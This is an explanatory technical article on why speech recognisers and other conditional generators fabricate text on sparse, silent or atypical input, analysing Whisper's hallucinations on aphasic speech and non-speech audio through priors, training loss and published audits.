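# Why generative models fabricate more when the input is sparse, atypical or uninformative

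## How a model fills in what its input does not say

Conditional generators are systems that take an input and write text that should follow from it, such as speech recognisers, image captioners, summarisers and programs that turn scanned pages into characters. Fabrication, which most of the research literature calls hallucination, is fluent output that the input does not support. For example, a speech recogniser may return a polite phrase for a recording of an empty room, or an image captioner may mention a fork on a table that has none.

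These errors seem to cluster where the input carries little information, or carries it in a form that was rare in the training data. We can see why this might happen using basic probability theory, which applies to sound, pictures and text alike.

### Writing text one piece at a time

A conditional generator assigns a probability to every possible output text $y$ given an input $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$. Nobody can list every possible text, so the model builds the probability out of small steps:

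$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the next word (or piece of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is everything written so far. At each step the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks an entry and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the text.

Most of these systems have an encoder, which turns the input into internal numbers, and a decoder, which writes text from them. Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), works this way on 30-second stretches of sound. They call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model". A language model captures which text tends to follow which, so the decoder uses both the audio and its own text so far at every step. If the audio contributed nothing, the text so far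 would still be enough to produce decent English. Some newer recognisers rely even more on a language model. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes a design in which a speech encoder feeds a general-purpose large language model, which writes the text. Developers often leave that model unchanged when they adapt the system to speech.

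### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The term $p(y)$ is the prior, the probability that the model would write $y$ if the input carried no information. The term $p(x \mid y)$ measures how well the input fits $y$. If the input fits every candidate text equally well, $p(x \mid y)$ is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the probability of each text is just its prior, $p(y)$.

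A recogniser might have only two candidates for a short clip, "thank you" with a prior of 0.9 and "tank view" with a prior of 0.1. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of "thank you". The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by how strongly the sound favours one candidate over the other. A clear recording might favour "tank view" by 50 to 1, which makes the final odds 50 to 9 in favour of "tank view".

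| Evidence for "tank view" | Probability of "tank view" | Probability of "thank you" | Likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 85% | 15% | tank view |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 75% | thank you |
| 1 to 1 (silence) | 10% | 90% | thank you |

In the middle row, the sound points to "tank view", but the likeliest output is still "thank you". That output is more likely to be right if nine in ten speakers really do say "thank you". However, a speaker who said "tank view" will get a wrong transcript until the sound supports "tank view" over "thank you" by more than 9 to 1.

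The last column matters because many systems always take the likeliest word at each step. Given a hundred silent clips, such a system returns "thank you" every time, whereas a model that drew words at random in proportion to their probabilities would return "tank view" for about ten of them. Even if the prior were spread over thousands of phrases and the most common had a probability of only 2%, the system would still return that phrase every time. Its output therefore collapses onto stock phrases.

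Real recognisers do something close to this, and not only over silence. For the dataset HALAS, annotators listened to 3,611 difficult clips from company earnings calls and marked fabricated text in the output of seven recognisers. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, report that each model's ten commonest fabrications made up 55% of all it produced, on average, and the commonest thirty made up 75%. Thirteen phrases turned up in the lists of all seven models, among them "thank you", "okay" and "you know". (They chose clips on which the models disagreed with one another, so the dataset says little about how often fabrication happens in ordinary use.)

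### Do real networks behave this way?

A neural network computes $p(y \mid x)$ directly, without multiplying out the terms of Bayes' rule, so only experiments can show whether it behaves like the two-phrase example.

Engineers have for some years treated the prior inside a speech recogniser as something they can measure. Liu, Ma and colleagues note in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) that a network that converts sound directly to text learns an "internal language model" from its training transcripts. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), a common way to measure this model is to replace the encoder's output with zeros and run the decoder alone. The method is rough, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the speech comes from a different domain than the training data.

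Ambiguous pictures show the trade-off between prior and evidence more directly. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed five vision-language models (language models that also accept images) the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Adding a hint to the question, such as "It's Easter" or a remark that the answer starts with "r", shifted the answers towards "rabbit". When the picture plainly showed only a duck, "rabbit" was essentially absent from the output even with the same hints. This matches the table above, where a shift in the prior matters a great deal when the evidence is 1 to 1 and hardly at all when it is very strong.

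A model that gets better at using evidence may not get better at resisting false suggestions. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given object was in a scene. In some trials they cropped the picture around the object, which strengthens the evidence, and in others they kept the picture fixed and added increasingly confident false remarks to the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version at recognising cropped objects (78.3 against 67.9 out of 100) but lower at resisting the remarks (14.0 against 21.8). A false remark in a prompt differs from a prior learned in training, so this result is more an analogy to the Bayes account than a test of it.

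*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, across eight datasets of images and text, networks' predictions moved towards a single guess as inputs became less like the training data. This was the best guess a network could make without seeing any input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, or the prior. Kang, Setlur and colleagues traced the effect to the networks' internal signals, which line up poorly with the weights when an input is unfamiliar. The signals therefore shrink from layer to layer, and constants that do not depend on the input come to dominate the output. The networks they studied classified inputs or predicted numbers, and none wrote text. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

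Other networks produce absurd values instead of falling back on a default. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses both behaviours and argues that falling back on a default is in one respect more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion. The same is true of text, where a page of garbled letters alerts the reader to a problem but a plausible phrase such as "thank you" does not.

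### Sparse, uninformative and atypical input

An input can fail to settle the output for quite different reasons, and the right response differs with them.

Sparse input carries little signal, such as a half-second clip, a tiny thumbnail or a two-line news item. Uninformative input carries no signal relevant to the task, such as silence, a black photograph, or a chest X-ray paired with a question about the colon. In such cases, the evidence would barely help even a skilled listener or viewer favor one answer over another. The right output is often nothing, or "cannot tell".

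Atypical input contains the needed information, but in a form that is rare in the training data, such as a regional accent, the speech of someone with a language disorder, or an old typeface. For a practised listener, a recording might favour "tank view" over "thank you" by 50 to 1. A model trained on few similar voices extracts perhaps 3 to 1 from the same recording, which is too weak to outweigh its expectation of the more common phrase, so it writes "thank you". Answering "cannot tell" would harm this speaker less than an invented sentence, but it would still be a failure, because a practised listener could understand the words.

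Written input can be atypical in the same sense. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that asks whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The word "not" makes Fermi the correct answer, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because text that links him to relativity vastly outnumbers text that denies the link. In their mathematical analysis, when the prompt doesn't shift the model toward either candidate, the choice depends on the ratio of how often each appeared in training. They tested eight model configurations on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each with one decisive fact, and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it alone.

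### Fabrication and misreading

Some transcription errors are mishearings rather than fabrications. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "this guy" for "the sky", which sound similar enough that a person might make the same mistake. Annotators for HALAS were told to mark text as hallucinated only if it had "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. The scheme in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) also counts a significant change of meaning as hallucination, so a mishearing that reverses the meaning of a sentence could count as a hallucination in one study but not in another. Hallucination rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

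The definitions also don't separate errors by cause. Under the phonetic rule, "thank you" is a misreading when the speaker said "tank view" and a fabrication when there was only silence, though the same prior produces both. It is probably best to think of misreading and fabrication as points on a scale, along which the input contributes less and less to the output until it contributes nothing.

Inference makes the boundary even harder to draw. Suppose a table of facts about a person gives the place of birth as Paris, and a model writes "a French writer". *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) raises this case and notes that the person might not be French. Its human raters could mark a sentence "mostly faithful", and often did so for inferences of this kind. The word "French" comes from the prior that most people born in Paris are French, so it is usually right. Whether it counts as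 an error depends on the reader, since someone checking the table wants only what is in it, while someone skimming for a rough idea may welcome the addition.

### Why training permits it

Developers train these models on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, adjusting them to lower the average loss. The loss on one example is $-\log p(\text{correct output} \mid \text{input})$, which is small when the model gave the correct output a high probability. How much higher would the average loss be if the model did not use its input?

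Write $A$ for the answer, $V$ for the evidence (an image, say) and $Q$ for whatever else the model has, such as a question. For a recogniser, $A$ can be the next word, $V$ the audio and $Q$ the words so far. Fix one particular question and image. A standard result called Gibbs' inequality establishes that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and that the lowest value is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Averaging over all questions and images gives

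$$\min L_{\text{uses } V} = H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Now do the same for a model whose output cannot depend on $V$. It can only match the true probabilities given the question, so its best loss is

$$\min L_{\text{ignores } V} = H(A \mid Q)$$

The difference between the two is, by definition, the conditional mutual information:

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

When a model ignores the evidence in its input, its average loss rises only by the amount that the evidence would have reduced uncertainty about the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) states this identity for models that answer questions about images. If the answer has 0.6 bits of uncertainty without the image and 0.4 bits with it, ignoring the image adds 0.2 bits of loss per example. For yes-or-no questions, those figures correspond to a model that gets about 85% right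 from the question alone and about 92% right with the image.

The identity compares the best possible losses and does not show that training will produce a model that ignores its input. Training does exploit a gain of 0.2 bits, and in speech ignoring the input raises the loss far more, because audio usually determines the words. The identity does show that training favours using the evidence only as much as the evidence helps *on average, over the training data*. Unusual inputs barely affect that average. Suppose one clip in a thousand is silent, and on those clips the model gives the empty transcript a probability of only one half. This adds one bit to the loss on each silent clip, but only a thousandth of a bit to the average loss per clip. The model's behaviour on kinds of input that never occur in training does not affect the training loss at all.

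Training targets that are empty or decline to answer are rare. Whisper's training data included segments without speech, but Radford and colleagues sampled them at a reduced rate. In the two-phrase example, the empty transcript is a third candidate, and its prior is low if few training transcripts are empty. To output nothing when the audio is silent, the model must then have learned to treat silence as positive evidence for an empty transcript.

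Training can also teach a model to fabricate, when the correct outputs contain information that can't be inferred from the input. Many of Whisper's training transcripts named the speaker, though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is speaking. As a result, early versions wrote plausible names that were almost always wrong. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

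In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 2 7B a final round of training on trivia questions and varied only the target answers. When all the targets were true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they changed the target to "I don't know" for the training questions the model could not already answer, it increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar test questions instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets without regard to familiarity, the model said "I don't know" as often on easy questions as on hard ones. So for a model to learn to decline when its input is poor, the training examples have to pair declining with poor inputs.

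They got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its outputs. On four-option questions, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess lost 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but declined to answer them when declining lost no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that guessing persists because the field's usual training and test procedures reward it over admitting uncertainty.

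### Measuring support, error and abstention

The comparison between a model with its input and a model without it also works for single words. Define the support score of a word as

$$s_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The score is positive when the input raised the word's probability and negative when the input lowered it. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information, and *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) uses it to choose words when a summariser is uncertain. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average score over the data equals the mutual information from the loss identity, so the 0.2 bits above is also an average support score.

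When the audio favors "tank view" over "thank you" by 50 to 1, "tank view" scores about +3.1 bits. Over silence both phrases score zero, since the input changed nothing. At 3 to 1 the model writes "thank you", which scores −0.26 bits because the audio made it less likely, and rejects "tank view", which scores +1.3. Contrastive decoding, which chooses words by this support score instead of by probability, would fix this clip, but if the prior is accurate it would be wrong on three out of four clips like it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about ambiguous images, where suppressing the prior can throw away a useful inference. A score near zero doesn't prove fabrication either. "America" is so likely after "the United States of" that even clear audio barely raises its probability.

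The standard measure in speech is cruder. The word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ counts substituted words, $D$ deleted words, $I$ inserted words (those in the output that match nothing in the correct text) and $N$ the words in the correct text. The character error rate is the same sum over characters. If someone says "tank view" and the model writes "thank you for watching", there are two substitutions and two insertions against two correct words, an error rate of 200%. One of the HALAS recognisers had a rate of 110.5% over the whole dataset. For silence $N$ is zero and the rate has no value at all, so researchers count how often any text appears.

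The error rate alone is not enough to tell whether a transcript contains fabrication. Misrecognized words can produce a high rate without any fabrication, and Barański and colleagues found fabrications in HALAS clips with error rates as low as 6.25%, the equivalent of one wrong word in sixteen. Insertions are a better clue, though a model can also fabricate by substituting words.

Abstention means returning nothing, or stating that the input does not settle the answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests language models on unanswerable questions, accepts "I don't know", a clear expression of uncertainty, or an objection to the question itself as abstention, but not a plain answer without caveats. False abstention means declining to answer when the input was good enough. Drawing on several earlier studies, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that a model may fail to abstain even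 though its internal state contains usable signs that the question has no answer. If so, models sometimes fail to abstain because those signs are not linked to the output.

### What the account predicts

If this explanation is right, models should fabricate more when the input contains less information. For atypical input, what matters is how much information the model extracts, which may be much less than the input contains. The fabricated text should also resemble the training data and vary little from one poor input to the next.

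Cutting a speech recogniser's link to the audio is not always enough to make it fabricate fluent text, which limits how far this account can go. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last block of the encoder in two speech recognisers. Nearly every transcript was wrong, but the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they had judged was a fluent fabrication. One possible reason is that a damaged encoder sends the decoder misleading numbers rather than none. Another is that these decoders are weaker language models than Whisper's. One of the two predicts each piece of text without regard to the pieces before it, so it has little prior to draw on.

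An image can also mislead a model by itself. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines vision-language models that affirm a wrong colour, state or material for an object. How far the image pushed the model towards "yes" strongly predicted these errors, while the language prior predicted them barely better than chance. Such errors need not become more common as the image becomes less informative.

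The cleanest test keeps the model fixed and removes information from the input in steps. Comparisons between groups of speakers or photographs are weaker evidence, because the groups usually also differ in ways other than how much information they give the model.

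## Whisper and speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with aphasia struggle to find words or build sentences, and many also have trouble understanding, reading or writing. Kollapally and Akers, in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia* (2025), cite estimates of 100,000 to 180,000 new cases a year in the United States, where over two million people live with the condition.

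Someone with aphasia may stop for several seconds in the middle of a sentence, abandon a word halfway, repeat a phrase or produce a word that does not exist. Recordings of such speech are sparse, because they have long stretches with no voice, and atypical, because the speech is unlike most of a recogniser's training data. They are a natural place to look for fabrication, but the combination makes it difficult to work out which property is responsible.

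### The 2023 test

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia retell fairy tales, describe pictures and talk about their lives. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, with 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group. They ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

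Checking some 26,000 transcripts by hand would have taken a long time, but the researchers had noticed that fabricated text tended to change from one run to the next, while correctly transcribed text stayed the same. They therefore compared the April and May transcripts of each segment, and reviewed by hand those that differed by more than one word and contained more words than the speaker had said. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript added an instruction to dip something in egg wash.

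The review confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia (92 segments) and 1.2% for controls (95 segments). When Koenecke and colleagues compared only speakers of similar age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%.

Whisper usually transcribed the spoken words in these segments correctly, then added words that no one had said. When one speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

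Some segments failed in both runs, so the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with fabrications. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful, and sorted the harms into three overlapping classes:

- Perpetuation of violence (19% of the 312) covers invented violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes about groups of people. A speaker describing a boy and an umbrella got a transcript in which "he killed a number of people".
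- Inaccurate associations (13%) are invented names, relationships or illnesses.
- False authority (8%) covers text that imitates a video presenter, thanks an audience or sends the reader to a website. One story about a ball going through a window ended with the address of the US disaster agency.

The classes describe what the text says. Nobody acted on these transcripts, and the 38% is not a measure of injuries or wrong decisions.

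Koenecke and colleagues connect the false-authority phrases to news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. These reports are weak evidence about Whisper's own training data, because they describe what OpenAI did with its output. The phrases themselves are better evidence that Whisper learned from video captions. People who make videos often end by thanking viewers, which someone telling the story of Cinderella would almost never do, so a prior learned from video captions would favour this ending.

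### Are the pauses to blame?

Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses cause the difference between the groups, because they leave Whisper with background noise to transcribe. To test this, they ran a voice activity detector, a separate model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. On average, 41% of an aphasic segment contained no voice, compared with 15% of a control segment. Segments with fabrications were 29% non-vocal, compared with 26% for segments without them.

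The last comparison looks like support for the hypothesis, but it mixes the two groups. Speakers with aphasia supplied about half of the segments with fabrications and only two fifths of the rest. The segments with fabrications would therefore contain more silence even if silence had no effect at all, and this accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. Within each group, very little is left:

| Speakers | Non-vocal share, with fabrication | Non-vocal share, without fabrication |
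|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control | 16.2% | 15.4% |

A logistic regression gives a fuller answer. It estimates how much each factor changes the log-odds of a fabrication (the natural logarithm of the odds) when the other factors stay the same. Koenecke and colleagues fitted one to 10,830 segments and found a coefficient of 0.951 for the non-vocal share, 0.056 for each word spoken and 0.368 for having aphasia. The groups differed by 26 percentage points in non-vocal share, and the aphasic segments were on average four words shorter (12 words against 16). So the expected difference between the groups is roughly

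$$\underbrace{0.26 \times 0.951}_{\text{more pauses}} \; - \; \underbrace{4 \times 0.056}_{\text{fewer words}} \; + \; \underbrace{0.368}_{\text{aphasia itself}} \; \approx \; 0.39$$

The pauses add about 0.25 to the log-odds of a fabrication, which raises the odds by 28%. But people with aphasia also say fewer words per segment, which subtracts 0.22, so the two effects nearly cancel. Adjusting for both therefore leaves the gap between the groups about the same, with 0.37 for aphasia itself compared with a raw difference of 0.35.

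These estimates are all imprecise. The aphasia coefficient is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.77. The contribution of the pauses could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.47.

The appendix to *Careless Whisper* reports a more direct test of whether pauses explain the gap. Koenecke and colleagues matched aphasic and control segments on non-vocal share and speaking speed as well as on demographics, which left 2,352 segments. The gap grew, to about 2% of aphasic segments against 0.6% of control segments, when it should have shrunk if pauses explained it. (The appendix prints these as 0.02% and 0.006%, but that would be less than one fabrication in the whole subset, so they must be proportions.) The non-vocal share no longer predicted fabrication in this subset, although the length of the pauses in seconds still did. The size of the gap isn't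 reliable, since it is based on a few dozen fabrications at most and on the minority of aphasic segments that sound most like ordinary speech. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with pauses being the main cause.

There are at least two other possible explanations, neither of which Koenecke and colleagues measured. The words themselves may be atypical, so that Whisper extracts less evidence from them than a practised listener would. The position of the silence may also matter. In most of the published examples, the added text comes after the last real word, so a long silence at the end of a segment may be much riskier than several short ones in the middle. The non-vocal share does not distinguish between them.

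### How solid is the comparison?

The detection method misses any fabrication that was identical in both runs. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their count too low. It probably also makes the count unrepresentative, because stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" are the most likely to recur word for word. A strong prior should also produce these phrases most often. Koenecke and colleagues did not count invented text in other languages either, though they show a control transcript that drifts into repeated Chinese phrases and ends by thanking viewers.

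The dates of the runs also make the groups harder to compare. The control group's first run was on 1 April and the aphasia group's was on 28 April, while both had their second run on 3 May. If OpenAI changed the service between the first runs, the two groups were transcribed by different versions of it. The control transcripts also had more opportunity to differ, because their runs were 32 days apart rather than five. That would flag more control segments and make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

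The published p-value for the difference, 0.019, is what a standard test gives if the segments are independent. But each speaker contributed about 30 segments, and a few speakers with unusual voices or bad microphones could account for many of the fabrications, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. However, this zero refers only to the 187 segments on which Whisper had already failed. Suppose another service fabricated just as often as Whisper, but on unrelated segments. It would be expected to fail on two or three of the 187, and would have about a 7% chance of failing on none. Zeros from five companies make it unlikely that all of them were as bad as Whisper, but they don't show that any of them never fabricated.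 (Barański and colleagues later found fabrications from all seven recognisers in HALAS.)

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again. Only 12 still produced fabrications, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from controls. The segments from speakers with aphasia seem to have been harder to fix, though these numbers are too small to be sure. Luck can't explain a fall this large. Some improvement was expected because the researchers had picked segments that failed, but those segments had failed in 312 of 374 attempts in the spring. The researchers also re-ran 250 random segments from the whole collection and found one new fabrication, a request to "go see Dorothy Maxwell".

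In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) tested a remedy on the same recordings. They trained Whisper further to transcribe every hesitation and repetition, and in 1% of the training examples they paired pure noise with an empty transcript. The new model produced no harmful fabrications on the recordings, but it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. They removed the loops by deleting every piece of text that lasted less than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to have said it. Because they changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the empty transcripts contributed. The recordings were also chosen because an older model had failed on them, and OpenAI's own update had already fixed most of those failures.

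### The follow-up audit

Largely the same team returned to AphasiaBank for a broader test. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on 4,342 segments from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 segments from 216 controls. The paper was published in June 2026, but the transcripts date from October 2023, so the systems tested are now three years old. Google has since twice replaced the model that was tested.

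Every service had a higher word error rate for speakers with aphasia than for controls, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Error rates for speakers with aphasia ranged from 12% for Rev AI to 17% for Microsoft. Whisper tied for the lowest rate on controls, at 6%, but reached 14% for speakers with aphasia. In a subset matched on demographics, background noise and number of words, the gap narrowed to one to five points but remained statistically significant for every service. Matching on the number of words probably keeps the milder cases, because speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words per segment, compared with 100 for controls.

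Services also differed in how often they returned nothing. Google's model gave no output for 113 recordings and Whisper for 12, and more of these failures came from speakers with aphasia. An empty transcript of real speech is a false abstention. A service could avoid fabricating simply by returning more empty transcripts, but this isn't necessary. Amazon's service returned only nine, and Mei and colleagues found no fabrications in its output.

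They checked by hand the 1,198 files whose transcripts had scored worst on a set of automatic measures, and confirmed fabrications in 56, all from Whisper. That is at least 0.9% of all files. They only spot-checked the other services, so finding no fabrications there is again weaker evidence than it looks.

Of the 56, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. At face value, the rates are 1.2% for speakers with aphasia and 0.2% for controls, a far wider gap than in the 2024 study, where the two groups had almost the same number of fabrications. The search method probably explains much of this difference. Adding "thanks for watching" to a 100-word control transcript raises its error rate by only three points, so the file may never be selected for manual review. The same three words raise the error rate of a short aphasic segment much more.

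The overall rate of 0.9% is also further from the earlier 1.4% than it appears, because the 2024 study did not count cases where Whisper switched to a language other than English. This happened in 35 of the 56 files, and without them the rate is about 0.3%.

### Types of aphasia

Clinicians distinguish fluent aphasia, in which sentences flow but words may be wrong or invented, from non-fluent aphasia, in which speech is halting and short. The average word error rate across the six services was 13% for fluent and 21% for non-fluent speakers. Mei and colleagues also broke the results down by specific type of aphasia, and the table shows the word error rate for each, averaged over all six services. The last column shows the added log-odds of a fabrication by Whisper compared with controls, from a regression that holds pauses, noise, word count and demographics constant.

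| Type | Typical speech | Speakers | Word error rate | Added log-odds of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, with mild symptoms | 98 | 11.7% | 1.56 |
| Conduction | Fluent, but repeating others is hard | 32 | 15.9% | 1.43 |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with poor comprehension | 19 | 17.8% | 2.58 |
| Broca's | Halting, with better comprehension | 89 | 21.5% | 2.04 |
| Global | Halting, with poor comprehension | 12 | 30.5% | 2.98 |

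More severe types of aphasia generally come with more of both kinds of error. Whisper ranked third among the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia.

Speech recognisers make more word errors on Broca's aphasia, but Whisper seems to fabricate more on Wernicke's, in which speech is fluent but its content is unusual. One would expect this difference in fabrication if atypical words matter in addition to pauses, but it is well within the margin of error, and only 19 speakers had Wernicke's aphasia. Mei and colleagues also dropped every segment containing an unintelligible word, so much of the most atypical speech is missing.

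A simpler version of the regression, with a single term for all types of aphasia, agrees in direction with the 2024 study. Pauses predict fabrication strongly, with a coefficient of 2.13 for the non-vocal share. But the groups in this sample differed by only 12 percentage points in that share, so the difference in pauses adds about 0.26 to the log-odds, while aphasia itself adds 1.51. The estimate for aphasia is somewhat doubtful because it is affected by the bias of the search method and its published standard error of 0.35 looks too small. With only three fabrications among controls, even a plain comparison of the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.6.

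### What speakers with aphasia want from a transcript

Mei and colleagues also surveyed seven people with aphasia about speech recognition. Five used it often or frequently. Five said it worked "moderately well" for them, one said "very well" and one "not well at all". After seeing examples of Whisper's fabrications, all seven considered them a concern.

Six participants also compared versions of a sentence full of false starts. All six preferred the most heavily cleaned version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", to one that kept every "um" and repeated word. They felt it came closest to what they had meant to say. Some also thought a less tidy record could help them follow their progress in speech therapy.

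Seven people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but their preference makes it less clear what counts as a correct transcript. To turn broken speech into a clean sentence, a recogniser has to rely on expectations about what people normally say. Whisper already does this by default, often leaving out fillers and repetitions. A recogniser with no such expectations would not invent an ending for the Cinderella story, but it would also keep the "h- h- he he" that these users want removed. Leaving out a repeated word is much safer than adding a new one, so a developer could reasonably allow such omissions while trying to prevent additions.

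### Newer tests

More recent work on aphasic speech mostly reports word error rates and doesn't count fabrications separately. *Careless Whisper* and its follow-up remain the main evidence on how often fabrications occur.

*Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model, had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for controls. Error rates were higher for people with more severe aphasia. In the worst transcripts, Whisper either wrongly classified a stretch of audio as containing no speech or produced long fabrications. Any remedy that makes the model return nothing more often has to account for this, because the model already did so too often for some of these speakers.

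Very short utterances are difficult even without aphasia. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested Whisper on people naming pictures, where each answer is a single word with no surrounding sentence to help. The standard model did poorly. Further training on similar recordings cut the word error rate by 88% for healthy speakers but only 71% for stroke patients of similar age. Much of the difficulty therefore came from Whisper's lack of training on this kind of recording.

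Kollapally and Akers compared Whisper with three other recognisers. Even the most accurate had a median word error rate of about 21%, and every one produced too few verbs. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites these results as a reason why aphasia researchers cannot yet simply replace manual transcripts with automatic ones. *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a system for generating artificial aphasic speech, treats poor recognition as a sign of realism because it is so well established. It aims for speech that a recogniser gets 38% wrong, the average that earlier research found for real speakers with aphasia.

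### Changing the recording and keeping the speaker

These comparisons between groups don't show what about aphasic recordings causes fabrications. An experiment by Mei and colleagues comes closer to an answer because it changed the recording and kept the speaker and the words the same. In February 2024 they made seven altered versions of each of 241 recordings and ran these and the originals through Whisper. They found 150 fabrications in 1,928 transcripts, or 7.8%.

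Noise throughout the recording significantly increased fabrication if it was loud enough, and so did cutting the recording off before the speaker had finished. Ten seconds of silence at the beginning did not. This fits the account of prior and evidence quite well, since constant noise weakens the evidence for every word, while silence before the first word leaves that evidence intact. The result for silence also counts against the simplest version of the pause hypothesis, although silence in the middle or at the end of a sentence might have a different effect. Whisper produced more fabrications for speakers with aphasia than for controls (85 against 65), but the difference was not significant under any condition.

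In the shortened recordings, Whisper typically added one or two words that seemed to complete the sentence. While preparing their audit, Mei and colleagues found that AphasiaBank's time stamps were sometimes inaccurate enough to cut off part of a word or phrase, so they switched to longer segments. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues had used sentence-length segments from the same archive. Some of the fabrications they found may have come from clipped recordings, and if clipping was more common in halting speech, it would account for part of the gap between the groups.

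## Whisper on silence, music and noise

When nobody is speaking, the correct transcript is empty, so any text Whisper produces is a fabrication. Researchers can therefore count fabrications in tests on silence, music and noise without judging whether the text sounds like something that was said. These tests also avoid the main difficulty with aphasic speech, which is that it is often both sparse and atypical.

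Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest such tests. Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of their 301,317 non-speech recordings. Recurring outputs included acknowledgements such as "thank you", subtitle endings, fillers, applause markers and spellings of animal noises. About 84% of the recordings came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled by sound, and only 3% were silence or artificial noise. The researchers had removed all music because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. The 40.3% figure therefore applies mostly to everyday sounds.

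In a second experiment in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) found that the hallucination rate changed with the length of the clip. They take this as a sign that hallucinations arise partly because the decoder builds on its own earlier output. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, so changing a clip's length also changes the proportion of noise to silence. A one-second clip of an engine, for example, reaches the encoder followed by 29 seconds of digital silence.

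In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) benchmarked large-v3 separately on silence ("room tone", the faint background noise of a quiet room), music, and other sounds labeled as containing no voice.

| Recordings | Clips | Output contains words | Any output, even a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

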